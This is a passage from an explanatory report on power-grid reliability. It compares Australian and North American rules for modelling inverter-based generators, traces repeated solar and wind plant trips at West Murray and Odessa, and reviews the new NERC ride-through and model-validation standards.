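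AGL, a wind farm owner, responded that its plants had performed in line with their design, performance standards and licenses. AEMO partly agreed, because the national rules set no minimum requirement that would have prevented the cuts. The owners quickly raised the limits, from two dips to at least six at some farms and from five to 20 at others. On March 3, 2017, three severe faults hit South Australia within two seconds, and every running wind farm that had previously tolerated only two dips stayed on. AEMO later proposed a general standard in *Multiple Voltage Disturbance Ride-Through Capability* (2018).

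### What owners have to submit

Much of the Australian regime already existed in 2016, but the wind farms' counters still went unnoticed. A plant's owner negotiated performance standards with the network company, with AEMO's input on some of them, and AEMO used simulations to check whether the plant could meet them. According to the *Generating System Model Guidelines Consultation Paper* from the AEMC, which writes Australia's electricity rules, plants of 30 MW or more also had to supply block diagrams of their control systems.

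The main addition was the EMT model. The AEMC first asked AECOM, an engineering consultancy, about the cost of these models and the risk to manufacturers' secrets, and AECOM covered both in *EMT and RMS Model Requirements* (2017). Three submissions to AEMO objected that EMT models of some equipment were identical to the positive-sequence ones and therefore unnecessary. AEMO replied in its *PSMG Draft Determination and Report* that it ran large EMT studies every day to examine phenomena that positive-sequence models cannot show.

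The same document sets out a compromise on secrecy in which only AEMO may receive a model's source code, and other companies entitled to the model get an encrypted black box. AEMO's *Guideline for Preparation of a Releasable User Guide* (2018) requires instructions clear enough for an engineer who has never seen the plant to run the encrypted version. Holding the source code lets AEMO recompile old models when its simulation software changes, without depending on the manufacturer, which may have closed. But AEMO still works with black-box EMT models, so it cannot read every plant's controls.

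The guidelines are legally enforceable, according to an AEMO manager's presentation, *Australian Experience with EMT Applications to Power System Modelling* (Ramamurthy, 2024). They require site-specific models in both positive-sequence and EMT form. In the 2023 edition, AEMO defines a disturbance as one or more of several events, including faults, trips and rapid, large changes in the energy source. That definition seems broad enough to cover a series of faults like the one in 2016.

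Every model must also pass acceptance tests. AEMO had formal tests for positive-sequence models from 2013 and added EMT tests in February 2021. The new tests involve more than 400 EMT simulations for one generator model, according to pv magazine Australia's *Grid connection meeting the new AEMO requirements for simulation model* (2021), and batteries have to repeat them for charging and discharging. Unlike ERCOT's tests, AEMO's do "not assess compliance" with performance standards, according to AEMO's guideline, quoted in *Template* (2024), a guide to running the tests from the software vendor gridmo. Owners therefore have one less reason to submit a model that performs better than the plant, although they still have to show elsewhere that the plant meets its standards.

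Before connection, the owner registers model data from design calculations and factory tests, known as R1 data. During commissioning, the plant raises its output in stages and stops at agreed hold points, where engineers compare its measured response with the model before allowing it to go higher. Measurements on the connected plant then provide the R2 data, and AEMO accepts a model as R2 only after the owner shows that it meets the accuracy limits. Owners must keep monitoring the plant and report any breach of its standards as soon as they find one.

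### West Murray: from simulation to repair

The West Murray zone covers northwest Victoria and southwest New South Wales. It is sunny and windy, but it is more than 500 km from any major synchronous generators, and its long lines make the grid weak. Developers built many solar and wind plants there within a few years.

AEMO built an EMT model of South Australia to investigate the blackout and later built one of Victoria. In 2019, its simulations showed that losing one transmission line in West Murray would make the voltage oscillate 7 to 12 times a second without settling. Later that year, engineers staged tests on the real network and found the same oscillations, according to AEMO's *West Murray Zone Power System Oscillations 2020-2021* (2023). However, AEMO's *Analysis of Sub-synchronous Oscillations in West Murray Zone Power System in Australia* (2025) dates an observed 8 Hz incident to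 2018, so the simulations may have explained a known problem as well as predicting its return.

Lowering the solar farms' output did not reduce the simulated oscillations enough. An inverter runs the same fast controls whether it produces a lot of power or a little, so the oscillations depended on how many inverters were connected. From September 2019, AEMO limited the number of inverters online at five solar farms: Broken Hill, Bannerton, Gannawarra, Karadoc and Wemen. The farms had a combined capacity of more than 350 MW, and the limits halved their output for over seven months, according to pv magazine's *Grid constraints threaten to curtail more than 1 GW of solar* (2020). If they would otherwise have averaged a quarter of their capacity, they lost about 220 GWh of generation.

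AEMO, the solar farms and the local network company then looked for better control settings and found some that largely removed the oscillations in simulation. The inverter manufacturer, SMA, put them into new firmware, and engineers spent a week in April 2020 testing it on the real grid. The results matched the simulations. On April 24, AEMO provisionally lifted the limits, as it announced in *Constraints lifted for West Murray solar farms* (2020).

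The best evidence for the Australian approach is that AEMO predicted what a change of settings would do before anyone tried it on the grid. To do this, AEMO had to put EMT models of all the nearby plants in one simulation, because the oscillation came from several of them acting together.

WattClarity, which analyzes the Australian electricity market, called the belief that the problem was now under control "dangerously incorrect" and advised treating the case as one example of what could happen again.

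### A second oscillation

On August 20, 2020, a line in western Victoria opened because of a wrong relay setting. Wemen solar farm, one of the five that had just been retuned, tripped unexpectedly and lost 63 MW. In response, AEMO had the farm's anti-islanding and "vector shift" protection disabled. Vector shift protection reacts to a jump in the voltage angle, much like the protection that tripped three sites at Odessa two years later. It is unclear from AEMO's account whether Wemen's model included this protection, but months of detailed study had not prevented the trip.

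Within seconds of the line opening, the voltage across the area began to oscillate at about 19 Hz and did so for half a minute. Similar oscillations recurred, sometimes without any disturbance to trigger them. The worst episode for the solar farms, on November 16, 2021, lasted 37 minutes. AEMO's *West Murray Zone Power System Oscillations on 16 November 2021* (2023) reports voltage swings of 1.94% on the main grid and 17% at Bannerton's connection point. At Wemen, 35 of the 39 inverters tripped. No customers lost power, and AEMO did not consider the oscillations an immediate threat to the grid.

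These frequencies describe how often the size of the voltage wave rises and falls. If the size of a 50 Hz wave changes by a fraction m, 17 times a second, the voltage is

v(t) = V [1 + m cos(2π·17t)] cos(2π·50t)

which is the same as a 50 Hz wave with two smaller waves added, at 33 and 67 Hz. Since WECC considers its library models valid only up to about 10 Hz, a study using such models could easily have missed the problem.

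AEMO first looked for the source by elimination:

- Engineers switched off the automatic control of a large voltage-support device at Horsham. The oscillations appeared again the next day.
- They also appeared while Murraylink, a dc link to South Australia, was disconnected.
- On May 25, 2021, the line joining the two states' parts of the zone was out of service. The voltage oscillated on the Victorian side but not in New South Wales, so the source was probably in Victoria.
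- In three episodes Wemen was disconnected, had tripped or was producing no power, and the oscillations occurred anyway.
- Some episodes began as local electricity demand rose, but many did not.

That left a handful of solar farms in northwest Victoria. The recordings did not show which one was responsible, partly because the farms' clocks were not synchronized. In December 2021, AEMO published data from eight episodes so others could analyze them. As of February 2023, AEMO had still not confirmed a cause.

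A month later, AEMO reported in *Sub-synchronous oscillations in the West Murray Area* (2023) that the oscillations seemed to start when sunlight changed and that its models had reproduced them. The manufacturer already had a possible fix.

### What the scans found

The full explanation came in July 2025, from a joint study by AEMO and the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory. The engineers ran frequency scans on the owners' black-box EMT models and on the model of the grid. They then compared the grid's impedance Z_g, as seen from one farm, with the farm's own impedance Z_i:

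L = Z_g / Z_i

A small change in the farm's current alters the grid voltage, and the farm's controls respond by changing the current again. Each pass around this loop multiplies the disturbance by −L. If L equals −1 at some frequency, the disturbance comes back unchanged and the oscillation continues. To find out whether oscillations will grow, engineers use the Nyquist criterion: they plot L over a range of frequencies and check whether the curve circles the point −1. The full calculation uses matrices because the positive and negative sequences affect each other.

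AEMO scanned three solar farms, which it did not name. In weak sunlight, each had an internal resonance near 17 Hz. On its own, each became unstable only if the short-circuit ratio fell to about 2.5 or below, and the real grid at all three was much stronger than that. Each farm would therefore have passed a test that connected it alone to an ideal source at the actual grid strength.

The result changed when the engineers scanned the farms within the model of the wider grid. Weak sunlight at the first two farms created a resonance at 23 Hz in the grid as seen from the third. Connecting the third farm, also in weak sunlight, moved the resonance to 17 Hz and made it unstable.

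| First farm | Second farm | Third farm | Risk of 17 Hz oscillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong sun | Strong sun | Weak sun | Low |
| Off | Off | Weak sun | Medium |
| Weak sun | Off | Weak sun | High |
| Weak sun | Weak sun | Weak sun | High |
| Weak sun | Weak sun | Off | None |

Ordinary EMT simulations confirmed the pattern. Reducing the sunlight at the third farm caused small oscillations that died away when the first two farms had strong sun but persisted when they had weak sun. An update to the third farm's controls removed its 17 Hz resonance, and by July 2025 the farm was performing as expected.

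The models AEMO already held could therefore reproduce the West Murray oscillation, but the earlier studies had not revealed it. The problem in South Australia was different, because the wind farm models there had lacked the function that caused the blackout. AEMO acknowledges that conventional EMT studies are slow and can miss problems. Testing three solar farms, each in strong sun, in weak sun or switched off, with any one of 20 lines out of service, would take 540 simulations. Ramamurthy reports that simulating 30 seconds with AEMO's model of the mainland grid takes just under an hour, so the full set would take about three weeks on one computer. With a scan, an engineer can check a farm against a different grid strength in seconds.

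Even so, reproducing the oscillation took more than two and a half years from the first recorded episode. The success in 2023 is weaker evidence than the retuning in 2020, because by 2023 AEMO knew what it was looking for.

### Delays and cost

Developers complain most about how long it takes to connect. In a December 2021 article reproduced in Ramamurthy's slides, the journalist Giles Parkinson wrote that delays had lasted years for some projects and cost tens of millions of dollars. He blamed a complex and sometimes confusing connection process, of which modeling is only one part. The limits in West Murray also delayed projects that had not yet been built. When AEMO lifted the limits, it resumed processing new connections there and hoped to add about 1,200 MW within a year, according to RenewEconomy's *AEMO to resume new connections after solar constraints lifted in West Murray*.

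One cause of delay was the secrecy that protects manufacturers. Developers could not use AEMO's model of the wider grid because it included models of other companies' plants. They had to tune a plant without it, submit the design and wait for the network company and AEMO to find any problems.

AEMO's answer is the Connections Simulation Tool, which it funded with the Australian Renewable Energy Agency. The developer's plant model runs on one server and AEMO's grid model on another, and the developer sees only the point of connection. Ramamurthy expects this to reduce how often a design goes back and forth. It should also help with problems like the one in West Murray, since a developer could see how a plant interacts with neighboring plants before choosing the plant's settings.

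The stricter regime has probably been worthwhile in weak areas such as West Murray, where the alternative might have been to keep the limits or refuse new plants. It is harder to tell whether Australian models match the installed equipment better than North American ones do. Finding out would take a survey like NERC's in 2024, and the unexpected trip at Wemen is a reason not to assume that the models would match well.

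After the November 2021 episode, AEMO recommended more synchronized high-speed recorders and began considering whether new plants should have to detect an oscillation, work out their contribution to it and, if necessary, disconnect. Australia has since revised its technical standards for new connections. According to gridmo's *Template* for the performance standards, the new standards are mandatory for projects that had not received a response to their connection enquiry by August 21, 2025. Projects that had a response by then but no offer to connect may choose which of the new standards to adopt.

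## Why did the same causes of tripping return after repeated warnings?

Australian wind farm owners raised their ride-through limits within months of the 2016 blackout. In North America, the same kinds of trips recurred for years while NERC relied mainly on guidelines and alerts. Companies must reply to an alert, but they don't have to repair anything. NERC's June 2024 alert counted nearly 15,000 MW of losses. About 10,000 MW of that was lost between 2020 and 2024, well after the first warnings, partly because solar capacity had grown. Texas had 7,505 MW of solar capacity at the first Odessa event and 11,440 MW at the second, thirteen months later.

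### What NERC asked for

According to Utility Dive, NERC's alerts are advisories (Level 1), recommendations (Level 2) or essential actions (Level 3). NERC issued four Level 2 alerts about inverter-based plants before it issued a Level 3 alert in May 2025.

| Alert | What NERC asked for | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 (Level 2) | Stop trips on false frequency readings; recover faster from momentary cessation | Canyon 2 fire, about 900 MW; Angeles Forest, 877 MW |
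| May 2018 (Level 2) | End momentary cessation where the equipment allows it | San Fernando, about 1,000 MW; Odessa, 1,112 MW and then 1,711 MW of solar |
| March 2023 (Level 2) | Improve protection and control settings; report data on each solar plant | Southwest Utah, 921 MW; four western events in 2024, 3,210 MW in total |
| June 2024 (Level 2) | Report installed settings and model parameters | Few worksheets by the first deadline; many mismatched settings |
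| May 2025 (Level 3) | Make models match installed equipment; track firmware changes | Compulsory answers by August 2025 |

The table is a slightly unfair test of the alerts, because owners need time to act on them. The Utah event, for example, came only four weeks after the March 2023 alert.

NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Performance Issues* (2023), the text of that alert, lists actions that owners "should consider" and sets a deadline for replies, which NERC later extended by a month. In November, NERC (2023) announced that many owners did not have the requested data at hand. Plants totaling about 5,200 MW had protection set to trip at voltages and frequencies where NERC's standard prohibits tripping. About a quarter of the reported plants still had loss-of-synchronism protection with a threshold that made needless trips more likely, two years after this type of protection had caused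 the largest share of the first Odessa loss.

NERC planned to issue the Level 3 alert in the first half of 2024 but issued it almost a year late. In it, NERC acknowledged that owners were not following its voluntary recommendations. NERC called the new actions "essential", but owners still faced no penalty for ignoring them. Planners who had not adopted the recommended practices could say they would do so in 2025, 2026 or 2027, or choose "No Plans to Update".

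NERC also asked owners whether they had a process for comparing a plant's response to real events with its model, and another for telling planners about changes. *Update on NERC IBR-Related Activities* (Henry, 2025) presented the answers to both questions in September 2025, but NERC does not appear to have published full findings. In February 2026, NERC's Texas regional body was still planning to follow up on the replies, according to ERCOT.

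### The same plants at Odessa, a year apart

The two Odessa events show what owners did with a very specific warning, since their own plants had just failed. Gravois (2022), in *2022 Odessa Disturbance Update*, an ERCOT presentation, lists eight plants that lost output both times. (Another ERCOT count gives nine.)

| Plant | Loss in 2021 | Change before June 2022 | Loss in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
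| B | 150 MW, loss of synchronism | Disabled that protection | 133 MW, phase jump |
| C/D | 64 MW, ac overvoltage | None | 56 MW, phase jump |
| E | 21 MW, feeder underfrequency | None | 295 MW, ac overvoltage |
| F | 48 MW, inverter underfrequency | None | 47 MW, unknown |
| I/J | 205 MW, ac overvoltage | None | 196 MW, phase jump |
| K/L | 153 MW, momentary cessation | Replaced the plant controller | 131 MW, ride-through function off and auxiliary power lost |
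| M | 147 MW, feeder overvoltage | Disabled feeder protection | 147 MW, ride-through function off and slow recovery |
| N/O | 23 MW, unknown | None | 50 MW, unknown |

The owners of five of the eight plants had changed nothing by the second fault, when those plants lost 644 MW. The other three lost 411 MW even though their owners had taken action. NERC found only one plant that rode through the second fault because its owner had made changes after the first. Plant A lost 28 MW in 2021, did not lose output in 2022 despite having had no repair, and lost output again in January 2023. A plant's absence from the list of those that lost output is therefore weak evidence that somebody fixed it.

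### How one trip hides the next

An inverter has many protection functions watching the same disturbance, and whichever acts first shuts it down. If function i would trip the inverter at time t_i, the inverter trips at

t_trip = min(t_1, t_2, …, t_n)

The recording and the fault log show which protection function tripped the inverter first, but usually not whether another would have tripped it a few milliseconds later. If the owner disables the first function, the second may trip the inverter during the next fault.

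This probably happened at Plant B. Its owner disabled the loss-of-synchronism trip after 2021, and a very similar fault then set off the phase-jump protection. The owner disabled that too, and raised the overvoltage thresholds. When another fault hit West Texas in January 2023, the plant stayed connected but took seven seconds to recover because a setting limited its inverters to restoring 10% of their output per second. *Solar Generation Loss Event* (Gravois, 2023) reports that 111 MW was still missing one second after the fault. Each repair had worked, and the third failure was much milder than the first two.

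Plants R and T may also have had a second cause of tripping, hidden by the first. Their inverters tripped on ac overcurrent in June 2022, within a fraction of a millisecond. Both plants also had phase-jump protection set at 15 degrees, and measurements nearby showed the voltage angle shifting by 42 to 43 degrees over about a tenth of a second. If the inverters had not tripped on overcurrent first, they might well have tripped on phase jump. The owner's remedy was to raise the phase-jump setting to 35 degrees, which is still less than the measured shift. The comparison is rough, because the protection compares the angles of voltage and current while the recorders followed only voltage. But if a repair removed only the overcurrent trips, a repeat of the same fault could trip these plants again.

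False frequency readings caused most of the Blue Cut loss, and they have since returned in a different form. In July 2025, ERCOT described wind and solar plants that followed the voltage ride-through rules but cut their output after the fault. Some had calculated too high a frequency during the fault, so their controls reduced power as they would if the grid had a real surplus of power. In others, the plant controller interfered. ERCOT identified the problem only after it received high-resolution recordings.

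An engineer could look for hidden layers of protection by disabling one protection function at a time in an EMT model and repeating the fault. This works only if the model includes every protection function in the real equipment.

### What the Odessa repairs achieved

Investigators expected the planned repairs to prevent 95% of the June 2022 loss from recurring (1,633 of 1,711 MW). Based on Gravois's completion dates, owners had finished the main changes by mid-November at plants responsible for roughly 670 MW of that loss. The manufacturer was still testing its fix for overcurrent.

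After the fault in January 2023, Gravois concluded that it was difficult to tell how effective the repairs had been. Five plants with inverters from the worst-affected manufacturer lost only 6 MW between them, compared with 984 MW at Odessa, and all five recovered within half a second. But the largest phase jump at any of them was 13.1 degrees, so even the old 15-degree setting would probably not have tripped them. The voltage dips were also shallower than at Odessa.

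Plants that had failed for other reasons did less well. Seven of the eight that lost output in January 2023 had been involved at Odessa. ERCOT's *West Texas Solar & LFL Event* (2024) follows five repeat plants across four events, the last in October 2023. Their combined losses in successive events were 261, 237, 129 and 140 MW. Plant K/L accounted for most of the 140 MW. Its owner had switched momentary cessation back on after 2022 because the inverters recovered even more slowly without it. The change should have improved recovery, but the plant still did not meet ERCOT's ride-through requirements.

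The better evidence of progress comes from the whole Texas fleet. *Grid Transition and Performance* (Huang, 2025) reports that solar capacity had reached 35,123 MW by October 2025, three times the level of June 2022, yet ride-through events had stayed below 500 MW. If nothing had changed, a larger fleet should have produced larger losses. But there may have been no fault in those years that tested as many plants as severely as the one in 2022.

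### The West in 2024 and Texas in 2026

On the western grid there was less sign of improvement. CAISO, NERC, and WECC analyzed four events in 2024, all after faults that the protection cleared normally:

- March 25: 1,046 MW lost at 28 solar and wind plants in California.
- May 12: 532 MW lost at eight solar plants in the PacifiCorp East area, which includes Utah.
- May 20: 698 MW lost at 22 plants in California. It was after 9 p.m., so nearly all of this was wind and battery power.
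- June 15: 934 MW lost at 37 solar, wind and battery plants in California, during a wildfire.

Three of the four events took place in the area run by CAISO, which had put ride-through requirements into its connection agreements in 2019.

In Texas, a fault on June 30, 2026 cut output by 401 MW at seven plants. *Recent Generator Ride-Through Events* (Moore and Valles, 2026) reports that two of these plants had failed before and still had unfinished repairs. One of the two was a wind farm, where 23 turbines tripped. Most of the other plants reduced their output or recovered slowly without tripping. ERCOT also questioned two plants that had in fact ridden through correctly.

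The 401 MW figure may overstate the problem. ERCOT had ordered several plants to cut output just after the fault, and ordered cuts were hard to distinguish from failures in its control-room data. Three solar plants that may have been following that order account for 266 MW, two-thirds of the total.

Four days later, four faults struck one line near Odessa in succession. During two of them, a nearby recorder measured the voltage on one phase at below 20% of normal. The loss was 214 MW in preliminary data, far less than in 2022, although Moore and Valles do not give the solar output at the time. Batteries also overreacted as the frequency swung between 59.97 and 60.20 Hz.

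### Which explanations hold up?

The guidance was voluntary, which explains much of why the same causes returned, particularly at the five Odessa plants where nobody had changed anything. Owners could also reply to a request without acting on it, so replies are a poor measure of repairs. WECC used the 2023 alert data to identify 77 plants whose settings did not use the equipment's full capability, and asked their owners to adjust the settings. Within about six months, 87% had replied, but CAISO, NERC, and WECC do not report how many changed their settings.

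Requiring repairs would not have been enough for plants B, K/L and M, whose owners made repairs and still lost output. Requirements also take time to work. According to Hariharan, an owner under the Texas rules has 90 days to propose a repair and another 180 days after approval to carry it out, and several plants failed again in the meantime. The prospect of a rule can even delay repairs. A participant in an ERCOT meeting in February 2026 said that owners were waiting for the process under the new Texas ride-through rule to finish before changing their equipment. In March 2024, RTO Insider had reported months of negotiations over that rule.

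Dependence on manufacturers best explains some of the slowest repairs. Owners could not write the new overcurrent control themselves, and one manufacturer with several repeat plants had gone out of business. How a manufacturer handles a defect also matters. The company whose inverters tripped on dc bus imbalance planned to update all of its inverters in Texas, with one exception, without waiting for each owner to ask. In January 2023, neither of the two plants affected at Odessa tripped, but one of them, Plant S, dropped from 81 MW to zero during the fault and recovered within a second, even though the voltage there never fell below 97.5% of normal.

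Cost is a weaker explanation for bad settings than for old hardware. Elevate (2025), a consultancy that advises plant owners, found that many Texas plants had settings that met the rules at the time but were well inside what the equipment could tolerate. Software changes could improve these settings, but even those cost money because they can require site visits and a new model.

Some owners couldn't tell what to repair because fault records were missing or wrong. At Plant F, 25 of 26 inverters went into standby in 2022, and commands from the plant controller overwrote the record of the cause. At Plant N/O, 38 inverters logged "Grid Overfrequency", but the table that translates the fault codes was wrong, so the 50 MW loss that ERCOT attributed to overfrequency has no known cause. Both owners widened their trip settings anyway, but both plants lost output again in January and October 2023,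 in smaller amounts.

Weak contracts probably matter too, but the Californian evidence is ambiguous. CAISO can send an owner a breach letter if a plant violates its connection agreement. However, the 2019 requirements do not cover some older plants, and the 2024 figures do not separate those plants from newer ones, so the losses could mean either that the contracts failed or that they did not apply.

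### The same pattern at data centers

Since 2022, large computing loads have disconnected unexpectedly in Texas and the eastern grid, and planning studies had not predicted these losses either, according to NERC (2026). Several events exceeded 1,000 MW, and in 2026 data centers in PJM, the grid that covers much of the mid-Atlantic, cut their demand by 3 GW within seconds, according to *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026). Losing load pushes the frequency up, so it can mask a loss of generation. In West Texas in October 2023, 179 MW of load dropped out together with 390 MW of generation, leaving a net loss of 211 MW. NERC issued a Level 2 alert on computing loads in September 2025 and a Level 3 alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), on May 4, 2026. The same step took almost eight years for inverter-based plants.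 The Level 3 alert covers seven actions, including collecting better model data and installing fault recorders. Companies had to report by August but did not have to take any of the actions, according to Industrial Info Resources' *NERC Issues Heightened Alert over Data Center Loads on US Power System*.

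## What do the new US reliability rules require, and which failures do they address?

On October 19, 2023, after years of voluntary alerts, FERC issued Order 901, which directed NERC to write enforceable standards for inverter-based plants. The order covers data sharing, model validation, planning and operating studies, and plant performance during disturbances. FERC noted in it that the industry had been "aware of and alerted to the need" to act since at least 2016.

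FERC required NERC to file three groups of standards: performance and recording by November 4, 2024, data and models by November 4, 2025, and planning and operating studies by November 4, 2026. FERC approved the last standards in the first group in July 2025 and the second group on February 19, 2026. Each standard then takes effect in stages. The dates below come from *Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026), a presentation for Texas RE, NERC's regional body in Texas. Its schedule has no date for MOD-033-3.

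| Standard | Who bears the duty | What it requires | Main dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRC-028-1 | Generator owners | Install disturbance recorders and supply the recordings | In effect since April 1, 2025; all older plants by January 1, 2030 |
| PRC-029-1 | Generator owners | Design and operate plants to ride through disturbances | Design by October 1, 2026 (smaller plants by January 1, 2027); operation once a plant's recorders are due |
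| PRC-030-1 | Generator owners | Analyze unexpected losses of output | October 1, 2026 (smaller plants January 1, 2027) |
| MOD-032-2 | Planners; owners and network companies | Planners specify the model data they need, and the others supply it | April 1, 2028 for planners; April 1, 2029 for suppliers |
| IRO-010-6 and TOP-003-8 | Grid operators and those who supply their data | Give operators inverter-specific data, and models consistent with the planning models | April 1, 2029 |
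| MOD-026-2 | Owners; transmission planners | Owners verify and validate plant models, and planners review them | April 1, 2027 for the planners' requirements; from April 1, 2029 for owners |
| MOD-033-3 | Planning coordinators | Compare the system model with actual grid behavior at least every 24 months | Not in the schedule |

The "smaller plants" are previously unregulated by NERC, have a capacity of at least 20 MVA, alone or as a group, and connect at 60 kV or above. Their owners had to register by May 2026, under a change that the law firm Steptoe describes in *NERC Proposes Which Reliability Standards Will Initially Be Applicable to Non-BES IBRs*. According to FERC, NERC estimated that this would add 491 US owners to the 1,343 already registered. Owners of still smaller plants have no duties under these standards. Planners get data on those plants from the companies that run the local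 networks, and Order 901 calls for using the DER_A model to represent rooftop-scale solar in aggregate.

### Trips and momentary cessation

NERC's previous ride-through standard regulated voltage and frequency protection settings. A plant could comply with it and still trip on a phase jump, an overcurrent or an unbalanced dc bus, as many did at Odessa. PRC-029-1 instead requires a plant to stay connected and keep exchanging current while voltage and frequency are inside defined zones, whichever protection function might otherwise trip it. The standard also restricts momentary cessation and requires output to return to its earlier level after the disturbance. The exceptions include four conditions in which a plant may disconnect to protect its hardware.

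FERC's *Reliability Standards for Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings and Ride-Through* (2025), the order that approved PRC-029-1, explains that the voltage rule also requires a plant to ride through up to four voltage deviations within any ten seconds. Wind turbines in South Australia disconnected in 2016 because their software allowed only two dips in two minutes. Under PRC-029-1, an owner could not use such a setting unless the hardware required it.

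NERC took the zones from the voluntary standard IEEE 2800. NERC considered stricter criteria but dropped them after industry objected. Industry representatives vote on NERC's standards, and they rejected this one three times before approving it on the fourth ballot.

Part of the resistance concerned equipment owners had already bought. An owner can get an exemption if the plant was in service when the standard took effect and its hardware cannot meet a particular requirement. A plant that needs only new settings or software does not qualify. This limit matters because bad settings caused many of the trips in the field. An exemption covers only the voltages, frequencies or number of dips that the hardware cannot handle, but it lasts until the owner replaces that hardware.

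Owners have until October 1, 2027 to submit their requests. The regional body that receives a request checks that the documentation is complete. The owner also sends the information to the planners and operators who need it, except for anything the manufacturer considers proprietary, so a planner may learn that a plant can't ride through a certain dip but not exactly why.

Nobody yet knows how many plants will be exempt. After the Blue Cut fire, some inverters could not end momentary cessation without major hardware work. These inverters make up a much smaller share of the fleet now, but many are probably still running. FERC ordered NERC to report on the effect of the exemptions around April 2029, 18 months after the request period ends.

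Ørsted, which develops offshore wind farms, asked FERC to reject the standard because developers might have to cancel projects for which they had already ordered equipment. Louisiana's utility regulator, by contrast, objected that the exemption favored owners of older plants at the expense of reliability. FERC approved the standard but told NERC to consider two further groups: plants under development that would miss the cutoff, and plants that connect through high-voltage direct current (HVDC) lines.

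NERC's draft revision, PRC-029-2, adds a narrow exception for plants connected through HVDC lines, which are often offshore wind farms. When the voltage onshore collapses, the line can't deliver the farm's power to the grid, so a device called a chopper turns the energy into heat in resistors, which need time to cool between voltage dips. According to Mali's *Reliability Compliance Update* of July 1, 2026, written for the grid operator PJM, the draft exempts such plants from the rule on repeated dips if the chopper can absorb the line's full rated power for at least two seconds. Owners must also document the limit and agree on operating measures with the companies that own and run the transmission grid.

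For a 1,000 MW line, the two-second minimum capacity is 2,000 megajoules. A fault that removes all the voltage for 0.1 seconds would add about 100 megajoules, or somewhat more if the voltage recovers slowly. Four such faults in a row would use only about a fifth of the minimum capacity, so the exception should matter mainly for longer dips.

The revision received 88% approval in a July ballot, with the New York State Reliability Council (NYSRC) voting against it, according to NYSRC's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2026). It passed the final ballot in August with 91% approval. NERC's board was due to consider it on August 18, and NERC had to file it with FERC by August 28, according to Texas RE's *NERC Standards Review Forum (NSRF) Public Meeting Agenda* (2026).

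The original standard took effect on October 1, 2026. On August 10, before it took effect, NERC posted guidance that lets its enforcement staff use discretion when owners miss the deadlines for the design requirements. Mali's *Reliability Compliance Update* of September 2, 2026 attributes this to a shortage of qualified manufacturers and vendors across the industry. Dependence on manufacturers had also slowed the repairs after Odessa.

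### Missing recordings and unexplained losses

PRC-028-1 addresses the gaps in recordings that hampered the Odessa investigations by requiring owners to install recorders, but it gives them a long time to equip existing plants. Of the large plants operating by April 1, 2025, an owner must equip half by the end of 2028 and the rest by January 1, 2030. Smaller plants operating by May 15, 2026 also have until January 1, 2030. Large plants that opened in the 15 months after April 1, 2025 get a 15-month grace period, and later ones need recorders from their first day of commercial operation.

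These dates also delay part of the ride-through standard. According to Coyne, owners can use simulations, studies and lists of settings as evidence that a plant is designed as required, but they need recordings as evidence that it operates as required. The duty to operate a plant as required therefore begins only when its recorders are due.

The owner of a 100 MW solar plant that opened in 2022, for example, needed a compliant design by October 1, 2026, and could use a simulation as evidence, perhaps with the same model that planners already had. If technicians entered different settings on site, the plant could still trip even though its design complied. The recorders may not be due until January 1, 2030, so if the plant trips in an ordinary fault in 2028, the owner may not yet have violated the operating requirement.

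The owner would still have to analyze that loss under PRC-030-1, which took effect for large plants on October 1, 2026. That is an improvement on the response to the first Odessa event, after which some owners neither identified a cause nor changed anything. But until the recorders are installed, an engineer may have to work from inverter logs and control-room data, which were not enough to explain several losses in Texas. FERC also directed NERC to make owners report how quickly their plants actually restore output after a disturbance. Planners could use these reports to find plants where an ordinary ramping limit slows recovery from a fault.

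Even with good recordings, analysts can miss a second cause of tripping that the first one masks, as happened at Plant B in Texas. PRC-029-1 also makes the owner responsible for that second trip, but only after it happens.

### Wrong settings and missing protection in models

MOD-026-2 is the main remedy for mismatches like those in NERC's 2024 survey. Owners must give planners a verified and validated positive-sequence model, and most must also provide an EMT model. The planner reviews the models and supporting documents.

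A model checked against an outdated settings sheet can pass verification with the wrong values, and verification is the only check the standard requires for protection functions.

The timetable is also slow. Owners' duties begin on April 1, 2029, but a plant whose owner submitted a model under the previous standards keeps its old schedule, which allows ten years between routine submissions. An owner who last submitted a model in 2018 must comply by April 2029, because the ten years will have run out by then. One who submitted a model in early 2026 could wait until 2036 for the next routine submission.

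Under MOD-026-2, the owner of a new plant must have a verified and validated model by April 1, 2029 or 365 days after commissioning, whichever is later. A solar plant commissioned in June 2026 could therefore operate for nearly three years before it needs one. ERCOT, by contrast, already checks the as-built model before commercial operation.

MOD-032-2 covers the data that go into the shared model of an entire grid. Planning coordinators and transmission planners must jointly specify the data they need, and they may ask for standard library models, user-defined models or both. Planners who accept user-defined models must share their requirements for those models with other planners on the same grid who request them. This could reduce confusion like that of the company that believed user-defined models were not allowed.

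Two companion standards, IRO-010-6 and TOP-003-8, require the models that operators use to be consistent with those submitted for planning, apart from changes needed for operations. This should keep operators from using an old value after the owner has corrected it for planners. But errors also carry over from one model to the other, so if the planning model lacks a trip function, the operating model will probably lack it too.

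### The dispute over older plants

The sharpest disagreement about MOD-026-2 was over EMT models for plants that opened before April 1, 2026, when the standard took effect. Owners of these plants have to supply an EMT model only if the transmission planner identifies the plant as needing one, and not if the manufacturer no longer supports it.

Six grid operators, including ERCOT and PJM, backed most of the standard but asked FERC to remove the exclusion for unsupported equipment. They argued that the exclusion moves the burden of obtaining a model from the owner, who has access to the plant, to the planner, who does not. Without the model, they said, they could not accurately assess grids with a lot of inverter-based generation. They also expected the exclusion to give manufacturers less reason to maintain models for the life of a plant, and owners less power to insist on it. They were also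 concerned that the definition of an older plant could include projects still going through the connection process.

NERC replied that an owner without the manufacturer's help would have to reconstruct the plant's behavior through extensive, expensive tests. Testing its response to a severe disturbance would require deliberately stressing the plant, which could endanger the grid. Planners could use a generic EMT model instead, with parameters from similar plants. NERC expected the number of excluded plants to shrink as newer ones replaced them, and it rejected the argument about incentives because the exclusion applies only where the manufacturer's support has already ended.

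FERC sided with NERC. It was not persuaded that the grid operators had identified a significant risk, and the law requires it to give due weight to NERC's technical judgment. FERC expected the exclusion to have a limited effect because an owner claiming it must document that the manufacturer no longer supports the model, and every plant that still has support must provide a model when needed.

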